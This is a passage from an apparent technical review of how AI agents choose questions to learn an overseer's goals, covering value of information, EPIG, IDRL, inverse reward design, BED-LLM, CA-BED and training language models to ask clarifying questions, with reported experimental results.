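The value of labeling a blue square depends on how many blue squares the agent will meet in use, and the pool from which it selects questions may contain few of them. If the pool has one blue square among 1,000 images but half of the next 1,000 images in use are blue squares, labeling that one square reduces the expected number of errors by 225. Learning a full bit about the goal prevents no errors if the agent will never meet an object on which the goals disagree.

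A direct question about the goal also needs an overseer who can answer it. With two possible goals, the direct question gives more information than the label only if the answer is more reliable. With more goals, it can give more information even if the answer is less reliable, because one label can only divide the goals into two groups. If the overseer might be sorting by colour, shape, size or texture, all equally likely, "Which of these?" gives 1.37 bits at 90% reliability, with the mistakes spread evenly. A label that separates two of the goals from the other two gives 0.71 bits. The direct question gives more information than this label as long as its reliability is above about 72%.

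Once the goal is settled, the agent should ask about the labels of hard cases. After two blue-square labels that agree, it is 99.7% sure of the goal, assuming independent mistakes. A third label can't change its decision, since a contradictory one would still leave it 95% sure. But it still has an even chance of misclassifying each blurred image.

A myopic agent that maximises value of information (VoI) makes this switch too early. After one label, it is 95% sure of the goal, so with 200 blue squares it still expects 10 errors. A second label has no value by itself, because a contradictory one would only bring the agent back to even odds. But if the agent requests a second label, and a third when the first two disagree, it expects 1.45 errors and uses 1.1 further labels on average.

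### Can a model find the blue squares?

Tamkin and colleagues tested whether a model can find the revealing examples by itself. They used uncertainty sampling, which requests labels for the examples where the model is least confident in its top prediction. This rule doesn't distinguish blue squares from blurred images, so its success depends on which examples produce low confidence. In two of their four datasets, an irrelevant feature usually accompanied the relevant one. In the other two, the test data came from new cameras or new reviewers.

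| Task | Source of ambiguity | Reduction in labels compared with random choice | Gain in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land bird or water bird? | background matches the bird in 95% of training images | 5-fold | 11 |
| Which animal is in the photograph? | new camera locations | 1.8-fold | 9 |
| Is there a person? | 90% of training images with people show a building, 90% without people show a tree | 1.6-fold | 2 |
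| How many stars did the reviewer give? | new reviewers | 1.3-fold | 1 |

In the bird task, the model selected far more pictures of birds on the wrong background than random choice would have. These pictures are the equivalent of blue squares, and nobody had marked them as special.

The benefit depended on pretraining. When Tamkin and colleagues started from randomly initialised image networks, uncertainty sampling gave no benefit or did harm. They found that a linear classifier could identify the bird and the background much more easily from a pretrained network's internal features than from an untrained one's. This may explain the difference, because a network must represent the bird and the background separately before a conflict between them can make it uncertain.

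Other studies of pretrained models had mixed results. *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Foster and Rainforth, 2024) lists four studies of image classification in which no selection method reliably beat random choice once the model had learned from unlabelled data. Gleave and Irving (2022) found the same for text classification. Bickford Smith and colleagues partly blame the tidy pools in such studies, where almost any image is worth labelling. The bird task is the opposite extreme because its few mismatched images determine which rule the model learns. The fivefold saving is therefore a poor guide to what an agent would gain on an ordinary task.

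### Information about predictions

Bickford Smith and colleagues also blame the usual objective of Bayesian active learning, which is to maximise EIG about all the model's parameters. Most work in the field has used this criterion, known as BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement). In 1992, David MacKay proposed instead seeking information about the predictions the model will have to make. Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal (2021) revived this idea in *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* under the name expected predictive information gain (EPIG).

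Let x* be an input drawn at random from those the agent will meet in use, and y* its label. Then

EPIG(x) = Σ p(x*) · I(y; y* | x, x*).

To calculate EPIG, the agent works out how much the answer to x would reduce its uncertainty about y* for each possible x*, then averages over these inputs. If 30% of the images encountered in use are blue squares and the rest are red squares and blue circles, a truthful blue-square label has an EPIG of 0.3 bits, although it provides 1 bit of information about the goal. If no blue squares are encountered in use, the label's EPIG is zero.

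EPIG can never exceed the information about the parameters. In their 2024 paper, Bickford Smith and colleagues prove this by applying the chain rule to y* and the parameters θ. Once θ is known, y says nothing more about y*, so

I(y; θ) = I(y; y*) + I(y; θ | y*).

The last term is the part of the parameter information that doesn't help with the prediction, and it can't be negative.

An agent can gain an arbitrarily large amount of information that doesn't help with its goal. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a Gaussian process, a model of an unknown curve in which nearby points have similar heights and distant points are almost independent. Only the curve's heights at inputs between 0 and 1 matter, but the agent measures the curve at M, 2M and so on up to M². For large M, each measurement adds about half a bit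 of information about the curve. As M grows, the total information rises without limit, while the information about the heights that matter falls to zero.

The same thing happens with real selection rules. In a simple classification problem with 100,000 candidate inputs, BALD chose points at the far edges of the data and did much worse than random choice, while EPIG did well. In another test, the model had to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, but the pool contained all ten digits, and the labeller marked the other eight "neither". EPIG did much better than BALD, and it still did well when the pool itself stood in for the inputs the model would see in use. On three standard datasets with two kinds of model, EPIG beat or matched BALD.

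EPIG also worked more consistently with pretrained models. The 2024 paper kept a pretrained image network fixed and updated only a small component on top. On handwritten digits, BALD clearly beat random choice with only two of the four versions of this model, while EPIG's advantage depended less on the version. On a set of colour photographs, keeping the network fixed also cut the time for one round of selection and updating from 42 minutes to 29 seconds, which matters if a person is waiting for the next question.

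Kirsch and colleagues show that maximising EPIG is equivalent to minimising the expected prediction error after the answer, but the expectation uses the model's own probabilities. The agent also needs examples of the inputs it will meet. If all its examples are red squares and blue circles, it will assign no value to asking about a blue square and will be unprepared when one appears.

### Learning enough to act

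An agent that acts over many steps can narrow its target further, to the differences between the plans it might follow. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that collects food for a person. The robot can move only four steps, and it doesn't know how much the person likes cherries, pears, apples or corn. Two routes could be best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A robot trying to learn the whole reward function would ask about all four foods.

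Their method, IDRL, works as follows:

1. Draw several reward functions from the current belief and find a good policy (a way of behaving) for each.
2. Pick the two policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question that gives the most information about this difference, update the belief, and repeat.

VoI is the limiting case in which only the decision matters. IDRL comes close to this, but it also treats an answer as informative if it shows more precisely how much better one policy is than another, even when it is already clear which is better. Step 1 limits these wasted questions, because a clearly worse policy will seldom be among the candidates.

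Lindner and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 questions about short clips of behaviour, they measured the regret, which is the reward lost compared with a robot trained on the true reward function:

| Choice of questions | Regret, swimming robot | Regret, four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| EIG about the reward function | 13.3 | 17.2 |
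| Random | 11.8 | 15 |
| IDRL, candidate policies updated once | 7.6 | 12 |
| IDRL, candidate policies updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Maximising information about the reward did no better than choosing questions at random, because it spread the questions over the whole corridor. IDRL began with clips near the starting position and moved on as the robot learned to go further. IDRL took about 40 hours to run, compared with two to three for the alternatives, because it had to keep finding new candidate policies.

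IDRL's advantage was smaller in other experiments. In a driving simulation, it did only slightly better than choosing queries by EIG about the reward. On a set of eight standard control tasks, with 1,400 comparisons each, it learned faster on average but did worse than choosing queries at random on a few of them. The answers in all these experiments came from a simulated person.

Lindner and colleagues also warn that IDRL may not be the best way to learn a reward function for use in other environments. If someone moves a wall and puts the pear within reach, the food-collecting robot won't have learned the reward for collecting it.

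Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, offer a compromise. Their agent tries to learn the reward function only up to behavioural equivalence, which means that it doesn't try to distinguish reward functions that lead to the same behaviour where it will work. The designer supplies a function f(θ, θ′) that measures how well two reward functions agree, and the agent picks the question with the highest value of

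Σ p(y | x) · E[f(θ, θ′) | x, y].

For each possible answer, the agent updates its belief, draws two reward functions at random from the updated belief and checks how well they agree. The best question leaves the highest expected agreement.

Suppose the classification example has a third possible goal, "sort toys by shape and everything else by colour", and the agent will never have to classify a toy. If the label of an ordinary blue square rules out sorting by shape, two goals remain. If they are equally probable, the agent still has 1 bit of uncertainty about the goal, so an agent that maximises EIG about the goal would next request the label of a blue toy square. If f is the share of future images on which two goals agree, f is already at its maximum for the remaining goals, and the agent can stop. Choosing the logarithm of the posterior probability as f gives ordinary EIG.

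Ellis and colleagues tested three versions of f in settings where the agent learned in one domain and then worked in another. In one setting, a simulated robot arm learned where to hold a spoon for a patient, and the researchers then applied the learned reward to a different model of arm. In another, the agent learned a person's standards for good writing from comments on a veterinary forum and applied them to a philosophy forum. All three versions beat EIG in the robot task. The researchers could apply only two of them to text, and both beat EIG on the forums. The largest improvement in any experiment was 85%. Simulated people gave all the answers, about 95% of which agreed with the true reward.

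The version of f that matched the final measure did not always perform best. On the forums, a version based on predicting people's choices beat one based on rankings, even when the final measure used rankings.

### Cases that never came up

EPIG and the method of Ellis and colleagues both need a description of the deployment setting, which the designer may not have. Without one, an agent has a stronger reason to learn the goal itself, including the parts that make no difference yet. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is programming an agent to buy flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward function until the agent picks the right flight in her test, a $7 nonstop, but she forgets to penalise overnight flights because the agent never chose one by mistake. The next time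 it shops, it buys a cheap overnight flight.

An earlier method, inverse reward design, treats Alice's reward function as evidence about what she wants instead of taking it literally. It assumes only that the function led to good behaviour in the test. From this, it can infer that the $7 flight was the best one, but not how she would rank the others. The active version offers Alice a choice between two reward functions, one that would buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would buy an $8 daytime flight. Both flights are worse than the one she chose, but her answer shows how much she dislikes flying overnight.

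Mindermann and colleagues tested this on a flight-buying task and a navigation task, each with 20 features, and measured regret in new environments. Even randomly selected small sets of reward functions did better than the original method after as few as five questions, and choosing the sets by EIG improved the results substantially. Large sets were better for the first question because they quickly reveal the best behaviour, while smaller sets did better later, when the remaining uncertainty was about the alternatives. The designers were simulated, and the researchers assumed that questions with large sets are as easy to answer correctly as questions with small ones.

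This method can't learn the weight of a feature that is absent from the test environment. If none of Alice's flights leaves at night, her choice among them won't reveal what she thinks of overnight travel. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) addresses this by choosing the environments too. The designer writes a reward function that works in the environments seen so far. The algorithm then proposes the environment expected to give the most information about the true reward, and the designer revises the function to handle it.

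In a simulated driving task, selecting scenes by expected information gain (EIG) produced better rewards than proposing random scenes or the most crowded ones (p < 0.05). He and Dragan also asked 14 robotics experts from their own institution to design rewards over four rounds. When EIG selected the scenes, the experts' final designs broke the fewest of seven driving rules, such as not colliding and not leaving the road. Some of the scenes rated highest as edge cases showed failures that broke none of the rules, including several near-collisions, so an automatic search for rule violations would have missed them.

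The scenes serve the same purpose as the blue square. The designer responds to a particular scene, but the algorithm chooses that scene for what the response will reveal about the goal.

### Rules, cases and demonstrations

Whether an agent should ask for rules or for judgements of cases depends partly on the people who answer. Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, compared three kinds of question a robot might ask about a physical task. In a feature query, the robot asks about a rule, such as whether the grip matters. In a label query, it performs the task and asks whether it did it correctly. In a demonstration query, it sets up a starting position and asks the person to show it what to do.

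In the first experiment, 12 people learned four simple tasks from videos and asked whatever they wanted, about 41 questions each. In the second, 18 people taught a humanoid robot to pour cereal, add salt and pour a soft drink, and then answered its questions.

| | Feature | Label | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people's own questions | 82% | 14% | 4% |
| Ranked smartest when the robot asked | 13 of 18 | 3 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
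| Ranked easiest to answer | 5 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| Seconds for the robot to ask | 9.6 | 14.1 | 7.4 |
| Seconds for the person to answer | 7.2 | 3.3 | 24.1 |

The differences in smartness were significant, but the differences in ease were not. Feature and label queries took about the same total time because the robot had to perform the whole motion before it could ask for a label. A software agent can display a case immediately, so label queries would take it less time.

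Four people didn't understand the robot's first feature query, and the experimenter had to repeat it. The answer to a label query can leave out a condition. One participant told the robot "yes" but later explained that the answer applied only to a full box. But label queries can also reveal options that people wouldn't demonstrate. The robot proposed one valid way of pouring cereal that was quite unlike anything the participants had shown it, probably because they found it hard to move the arm through that region. Cakmak and Thomaz scripted the questions and tied each kind to one task, so the experiment doesn't measure which kind teaches a robot the most.

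A larger experiment with a language model did measure learning. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, gave 388 people five minutes each to convey their preferences to GPT-4. The model then estimated how likely each person was to say "yes" to new cases. The three tasks were recommending articles, judging when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and deciding which email addresses a website should accept.

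Participants in some groups answered GPT-4's open questions, answered its yes-or-no questions, or judged examples it had made up. The researchers call these three methods generative active task elicitation (GATE). Participants in other groups described in writing what they wanted or, for articles only, labelled items from a pool. GPT-4 chose its questions in response to a prompt, without computing any of the criteria, so the experiment mainly compares forms of question.

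The GATE methods beat written descriptions in six of ten comparisons on final accuracy, and in seven of ten when the score also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions did better in every task, although the difference for the moral question was not significant. For articles, open questions did significantly better than labels from a pool, whether the pool items were random or chosen for variety. People can easily describe their interests, and one sentence about a hobby covers many articles.

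Participants generally found answering GPT-4's questions less demanding than writing a description. The conversations also didn't appear to change what participants wanted, since they judged the test cases much as the people who had written descriptions did. This gives some support to the assumption that asking a question doesn't change the overseer's preferences.

In the email task, by contrast, only the made-up examples improved significantly on asking nothing, and written descriptions made the predictions slightly worse. This may be partly noise, but Li and colleagues noticed that some participants had stated rules they didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or ".co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". An agent that took the written rule as the goal would have rejected that address, but asking the participant about the address would have exposed the mistake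 in the rule.

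## Getting beliefs and predicted answers from a language model

In the email experiment, GPT-4 chose its questions without computing any criterion. An agent can compute one when goals and questions are sentences by asking a language model for the hypotheses, the candidate questions and the probability of each answer. For example, the model can suggest that the overseer wants dated file names and has finished with the drafts, and it can predict how such an overseer would answer "Do you still need the old drafts?" But these outputs don't necessarily form a coherent belief, and methods differ in which outputs they rely on.

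### BED-LLM step by step

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, use an ordinary language model without any further training. At each turn, their method works as follows:

1. The model lists possible hypotheses in a single reply to a prompt that asks for variety.
2. The method checks every hypothesis against the conversation. If the model gives any of the overseer's earlier answers a probability below 0.2 under a hypothesis, the method rejects that hypothesis.
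3. It treats the remaining hypotheses as equally likely. Those that still fit after the next answer stay on the list.
4. The model proposes several questions with fixed answers.
5. For each question and hypothesis, the method reads off the probability that the model gives to each answer, and computes the question's expected information gain (EIG).
6. The agent asks the question with the highest EIG, adds the answer to the conversation and returns to step 1.

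Step 5 uses the second form of the EIG, averaging over the hypotheses on the list.

Suppose the model lists four possible overseers. One needs the drafts for an audit, one likes to keep old versions, one has forgotten about them, and one wants to be rid of them. The model predicts a "yes" to "Do you still need the old drafts?" with probabilities 0.95, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.05, respectively. The average is 0.5, so the answer has an entropy of 1 bit. The four separate entropies average 0.38 bits. The EIG is the difference, 0.62 bits.

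In their guessing games, Choudhury and colleagues aimed for 15 hypotheses and 15 questions per turn, which means 225 predictions. A short list of hypotheses can be enough to choose a question. In one game, ranking five candidate questions using 10 hypotheses gave the same order as using 85.

The model predicts each answer from the hypothesis alone, without the earlier conversation. A complete hypothesis already contains everything relevant, and extra text can distort the prediction. Including the conversation lowered the success rate in 13 of 15 comparisons. The conversation would be necessary if the hypothesis were only "the agent may delete the drafts", because earlier answers could contain information about the overseer that the hypothesis lacks.

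### When knowing the goal does not settle the answer

Many earlier methods for language models assume that each hypothesis allows only one answer to a question. The second term of the EIG is then zero, so the EIG equals the entropy of the answer. Under this assumption, the best yes-or-no question splits the hypotheses most evenly.

Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which the agent must identify a famous person. It already knows that the person is a man born in the twentieth century. These are their illustrative numbers, in bits:

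| Question | Entropy of the answer | Expected entropy given the person | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this person European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Is this person an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The answer to the question about metal would hardly help to identify the person, because an agent that knew he was Barack Obama still couldn't say which kind of metal he prefers. Yet the question scores almost as high as the one about Europe on the entropy of the answer alone. Keeping the second term requires no additional calls to the model, because both terms use the same predictions.

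### Goal first or answer first

The method samples a hypothesis θ and then predicts the answer y. An agent could also predict the answer first and then ask the model what the overseer probably wants, given that answer. The order makes no difference for a coherent probability distribution, since p(θ) p(y | θ) = p(y) p(θ | y). But a language model produces these four quantities in response to different prompts, so the two products may not be equal.

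Suppose a language model supplies the numbers in the first worked example (the hurried overseer), including the prior of 0.9 that the agent may delete the drafts. The question "Do you still need the old drafts?" has an EIG of 0.21 bits under these numbers. Now suppose that the same model, when asked directly to predict the answer, gives "no" a probability of 0.6. It also gives a probability of 0.99 that the agent may delete the drafts after a "no", and 0.05 after a "yes". These predictions imply a prior of 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.61 instead of 0.9, and an EIG of 0.80 bits. The predictions for another question could imply yet another prior, so the agent's belief about the drafts would change just because it considered a different question.

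Choudhury and colleagues prefer to start with the hypothesis because the agent only needs samples of whatever comes first, but needs full probabilities for whatever comes second. A model can give sensible probabilities for "yes" and "no". It is much harder to get them for a paragraph about someone's wishes, because the model could phrase it in countless ways and the entropy would partly measure uncertainty about wording. The opposite order may be better when the goal is simple and the answer is free text, as when an agent asks "What are the old drafts for?" only to find out whether it may delete them.

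If the overseer wants a program, the agent can form hypotheses about either the code or its output. The output is the better choice because two programs with different text may do the same thing.

### Overconfident priors and forgotten answers

Steps 1 to 3 of BED-LLM correct two faults in the beliefs that a language model gives when asked directly, the first of which is overconfidence. Choudhury and colleagues asked a model 200 separate times for a famous person who fitted two earlier answers. Most replies named the same few people, such as Vincent van Gogh, even though the prompt told the model to avoid the most famous names. BED-LLM spreads the belief more widely by asking for one varied list, removing duplicates and giving every hypothesis the same weight.

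The other fault is that some of the model's suggestions contradict answers it has already received. In one game, the answers had established that the person was male and often associated with civil rights or social justice, but GPT-4o-mini's 15 suggestions included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks, whom the filter then removed. GPT-4o also made such mistakes, and they became more common as the conversation grew. Choudhury and colleagues suggest that this happens because the answers each concern something different, which makes them hard to combine, and because a person's private wishes have little connection to the model's training data.

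The corrections have disadvantages for an agent that must weigh losses. Equal weights discard the model's information about how common each wish is. If the list had one hypothesis that allowed deletion and one that forbade it, equal weights would lower the agent's confidence that it may delete the drafts from 90% to 50%, and the value it assigns to a truthful answer from 1.8 to 1. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues keep a weight on each intent in REVOIR, which avoids this problem but relies on the model's own judgement.

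The filter can also create false certainty. If one answer in ten is wrong, an agent told it may delete the drafts should still assign a 1.2% chance to the overseer wanting them. But the filter rejects every hypothesis in which the overseer wants the drafts, because each gives that permission a probability of only 0.1. The agent then becomes certain that the drafts are unwanted. This rarely matters in a guessing game, but in the folder example, the 1.2% chance of losing wanted drafts accounts for most of the remaining expected loss.

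### Guessing games and film tastes

The main test of BED-LLM was 20 Questions with three sets of 100 targets: animals, celebrities and miscellaneous things. The agent knew the category but did not see the list. Another copy of the same model answered its questions. After each answer, the researchers recorded the agent's best guess without counting it as a question. They tested six models on each set, for 18 combinations in total. The times are for all 100 animals with Qwen2.5-72B.

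| Method | GPT-4o on animals | Average of 18 combinations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BED-LLM | 93% | 71% | 2 h 29 min |
| Answer entropy, without the second term | 88% | 58% | 2 h 46 min |
| Most even split, with one fixed answer per hypothesis | 83% | 55% | 2 h 31 min |
| Answer first, hypothesis second | 70% | 42% | 41 h 14 min |
| Model picks from the same kind of candidate questions by judgement | 70% | 39% | 45 min |
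| Model reasons before each question | 62% | 40% | 35 min |
| Model asks directly | 45% | 30% | 26 min |
| BED-LLM without the filter | 25% | 27% | 3 h 11 min |

Without the filter, the full calculation did worse on average than telling the model to ask a good question. With the filter, the crude rule of splitting hypotheses evenly scored 25 points higher than direct prompting, and the full EIG added another 15. BED-LLM beat both entropy-based rules in all 18 combinations. The poor result for the answer-first order supports the argument for starting with the hypothesis, and the answer-first order would be too slow for most conversations anyway.

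In a second study, the agent had to learn a person's taste in films. OpenAI's o3 wrote 200 profiles based on real ratings from the MovieLens dataset, and a language model played each person. The agent could ask five multiple-choice questions, each with a "none of the above" option, and then recommended ten films, which the simulated person rated from 1 to 5. BED-LLM's recommendations got higher ratings than those from direct prompting, but direct prompting was more competitive here than in 20 Questions. Choosing questions by answer entropy did not improve on direct prompting. Choudhury and colleagues explain this kind of failure with the example of a question about ice cream, whose answer is hard to predict but irrelevant to taste in films.

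In some runs, a different language model answered the questions, so the agent's response model was wrong. BED-LLM kept its advantage in 20 Questions, and its advantage with films was clearest when the two models came from different families. These results are encouraging, but two language models may still resemble each other more than either resembles a hurried overseer.

All six models date from 2024 and are far behind the models of late 2026. Hartmann and colleagues reimplemented BED-LLM in 2026, also with older models (Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B). Their version beat direct prompting in three of four settings and did worse in the fourth, where the larger model had to identify animals. Its success rates were much lower than the original ones in every setting, perhaps partly because the agent had to use one of its 20 questions to name the target. A related method, CA-BED, has been tested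 on newer models.

### Candidate solutions as hypotheses

In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) use candidate solutions instead of candidate goals. They call a task ambiguous if some solutions meet every stated requirement but are not what the person wants. The model samples several solutions and questions, works out the answer each solution implies to each question, and picks the question for which the answer entropy minus a penalty for asking it is highest.

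One of their examples is a request for "a function to search for an item in a list". The model writes four programs, which differ in what they return:

| Program | If the item is missing | If it occurs twice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "false" | "true" |
| 2 | nothing | first position |
| 3 | an error | first position |
| 4 | an empty list | both positions |

If the four programs are equally likely, asking what should happen when the item is missing gives 2 bits, because all four behave differently in that case. Asking about repeated items gives 1.5 bits, because programs 2 and 3 behave alike. For code, an external tool can determine these answers, so the agent doesn't need a language model to predict them.

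Listing every solution and asking the person to choose always reaches the maximum, but the person then has to read them all. Kobalczyk and colleagues therefore recommend questions that have few possible answers and divide the solutions evenly. They assume that people answer truthfully and that all compatible solutions are equally likely, so their criterion has the same weakness as other even-split rules.

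Ambiguity in a request is different from a model's own uncertainty. A model may produce conflicting solutions to a clear problem because the problem is hard, and asking the overseer a question is then a poor way to resolve the conflict. *CLAIM* (2026) has several language models answer a request before and after a simulated clarification, groups the answers by meaning, and selects the question that most reduces the entropy across the groups. The distinction matters for this method because the models may disagree either because the request is ambiguous or because some of them are wrong.

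### A separate model of preferences

Choudhury and colleagues describe OPEN, a 2024 method by Kunal Handa and colleagues, as using the language model only to propose features, while a conventional Bayesian model tracks how much the person cares about each. The Bayesian model is the linear Bradley-Terry model from the section on D-optimal design, so updates follow Bayes' rule and the agent doesn't have to rely on the language model to remember earlier answers. Like that model, OPEN cannot learn from free-text answers or about features missing from its list.

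### Looking several questions ahead

Uncertainty of Thoughts, published by Zhiyuan Hu and colleagues in 2024, simulates a tree of yes-or-no questions and picks the first question of the best path. Each answer removes every hypothesis that contradicts it, so one mistaken answer can permanently remove the correct hypothesis.

*CA-BED* (Arnould, Aziz et al., 2026) keeps the tree but lowers the probability of a hypothesis instead of removing it. It asks the model to write the probability of each answer as a number, because many current models' internal word probabilities are either unavailable or far too extreme. It then moves these numbers toward even odds to allow for mistakes. The method scores each path by the total fall in entropy, averaging over possible answers and choosing the best follow-up question after each. With three candidate questions per turn, two answers and two turns, the tree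 has (3 × 2)² = 36 paths. Predictions for the same question and hypothesis recur across the tree, so the method stores and reuses them.

They tested it on 20 Questions with 111 targets and on 100 murder mysteries, each with five suspects. They also tested a version of Uncertainty of Thoughts that makes the same allowance for mistakes but otherwise keeps its all-or-nothing predictions:

| Game and questioner | Direct prompting | Uncertainty of Thoughts with allowance for mistakes | CA-BED |
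|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57.7% | 90.1% | 82.9% |
| 20 Questions, GPT-5.4-nano | 28.8% | 78.4% | 82.0% |
| 20 Questions, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 61.3% | 75.7% | 82.9% |
| Murder mysteries, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 27.6% | 33.0% | 46.0% |

The allowance for mistakes made the largest difference in 20 Questions. Without it, Uncertainty of Thoughts identified only 60.4% of the targets with DeepSeek-V3.2. Graded predictions seem to matter more in the murder mysteries, where a suspect's statement is rarely conclusive, although the confidence intervals of the two methods overlap. So explicit calculation still helped newer models, but GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite are small. How much it would help a leading model of late 2026 is unknown.

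In 20 Questions, multiple-choice questions raised CA-BED's success rate to 89.2% and cut the average conversation from 12.8 turns to 8.8. In the murder mysteries, they lowered the success rate to 38.0%, because the model often wrote options that overlapped. An agent that offers the overseer a few options has to make sure only one of them can be right.

Another result suggests that part of CA-BED's advantage may come from keeping track of its belief rather than from its choice of questions. Arnould and colleagues gave the finished conversations to a separate reasoning model, which solved 94.9% of the murder mysteries from the directly prompted agent's conversations but only 43.0% from CA-BED's. For 20 Questions, the figures were 94.6% and 85.6%. Arnould and colleagues suggest that directly prompted models often name a specific candidate, which makes the conversation easier to interpret afterwards.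 Even so, the directly prompted agent had apparently gathered enough information in most of the mysteries but failed to draw the right conclusion from it.

### Training the skill into the model

This calculation takes time at every turn. BED-LLM took almost six times as long as direct prompting in the original timings, and 25 to 36 times as long as a trained model in timings by Hartmann and colleagues. The alternative is to train a language model to ask good questions immediately, so that the computation happens only once. STaR-GATE, a 2024 method by Chinmaya Andukuri and colleagues, fine-tuned a model on its own successful conversations. The method rewarded good outcomes and did not measure how informative each question was.

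Hartmann and colleagues use EIG as a reward in reinforcement learning. From the same point in a game of 20 Questions, their model continues the conversation in eight different ways. The training method computes the EIG of the next question in each, much as BED-LLM does. It adds a reward of 5 for naming the target within three turns and subtracts 1 for every other turn, then makes the better continuations more likely. For the first 20 of 40 rounds of training, it leaves out the EIG, because the untrained model rarely risked a guess. The model practised on 1,000 targets from 20 categories, and the researchers tested it on two new ones:

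| Model and category | Before training | After training | BED-LLM with the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, animals | 7.6% | 21.0% | 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, plants | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, animals | 35.0% | 39.2% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, plants | 11.8% | 13.6% | 21.0% |

The smaller model improved much more than the larger one. It also began to name specific candidates earlier, which the outcome reward alone would encourage. Hartmann and colleagues did not separate the effects of the two rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to EIG.

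Two other methods reward the information that a simulated reply actually brings. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) measures how much the reply changes the support for the user's goal in the model being trained. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) measures the change in support for the correct answer in a separate, frozen model. It also gives a bonus that depends on whether the request was ambiguous, so the trained model learns when to ask as well as what to ask. The frozen model provides a stable standard, which the trained model can't shift by changing its own beliefs. But the frozen model may already have information that the trained model still needs to ask for, or lack information that the trained model has.

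### Learning from a Bayesian agent

Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained a language model (the student) to imitate a conventional program (the teacher) that does the Bayesian calculation. The teacher keeps an explicit belief and asks the question with the highest EIG. The student, Llama-3.1-8B, learned from thousands of the teacher's conversations in three tasks: working out three hidden logic circuits from 18 tests, recommending a film after ten comparisons, and finding a secret word among 40 from feedback on its letters. Some versions of the student learned to write only the questions and final decisions, while others also learned to write down the teacher's belief at every turn.

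| Result | Before training | Questions only | Questions and beliefs | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three circuits correct | 0% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 100% |
| Best film recommended | 3.2% | 8.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% |
| Average attempts to find the word | 32.0 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

Writing down beliefs made little difference in the circuit task because each test reveals part of the answer directly. In the film task, the student has to infer the person's tastes and apply them to new films. Here, as in the murder mysteries, choosing questions and using the answers were separate skills. The student that wrote only questions had collected much of the information it needed, since applying the best possible inference to its conversations raised the success rate from 8.5% to 30.5%. Giving the same student the teacher's questions and answers left its success rate at 8.5%.

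The criterion for choosing questions still mattered. Students of a teacher that asked random questions recommended the best film 17.6% of the time, about half as often as students of the EIG teacher, when both groups wrote down their beliefs. Replacing the Bayesian program with Llama-3.1-70B as the teacher produced students that never solved all the circuits. A more exact Bayesian teacher improved film recommendations but made the circuit students worse, possibly because its questions were less predictable and so harder to imitate.

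A written belief can also become wrong. The student failed in about 2% of the word games, usually because it had dropped the secret word from its list of candidates. It then typically repeated one guess until it ran out of attempts. The teacher never made this mistake, so its conversations contained no examples of how to recover from it.

### Whether the skill transfers

On these three tasks, the teacher is more accurate than the student and takes little computation. A film conversation takes the teacher 3.3 seconds of CPU time, while the student that writes down its beliefs takes about 120 seconds on a high-end GPU. But someone has to give the teacher a complete list of hypotheses and an exact response model. A language model is worth training because it might learn to ask good questions where nobody can supply these.

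Li, Chang and Garcia tested this by training students on two of the tasks and trying them on the third, with the same format for all three. The students did well on the tasks they had practised and failed on the new one:

| New task | Untrained model | Trained on the other two tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All three circuits correct | 0% | 0% |
| Tests sufficient to identify the circuits | 45.7% | 4.7% |
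| Best film recommended | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Average attempts to find the word | 30.6 | 30.0 |

Training on films and words made the model's questions about circuits much worse. The researchers also trained student models to rank eight candidate questions by EIG on two tasks, then tested them on the third. Each task was held out in turn, and no student clearly beat both the untrained model and a control trained on shuffled rankings. The students had learned procedures for particular puzzles. Each condition had only one training run, but the students failed on all three held-out tasks.

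Hartmann and colleagues found slightly more transfer after training on a wider range of targets. They tested their 20 Questions models on MediQ, where the model questions a simulated patient before answering a medical question. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6%, and it committed to a wrong answer less often (33.4%, down from 36.1%). The larger model's accuracy barely changed, from 54.1% to 54.2%, and it committed to a wrong answer more often (22.2%, up from 20.7%). Linlu Qiu and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained to imitate a Bayesian model's predictions could apply what they learned to new kinds of recommendations, but, as Li, Chang and Garcia point out, those models did not have to choose what to ask. An agent trained on guessing games may therefore be no better at asking about a folder, where the user could want any number of things and a wrong conclusion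 can lead the agent to delete someone's files.

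## What current agents ask and how people answer

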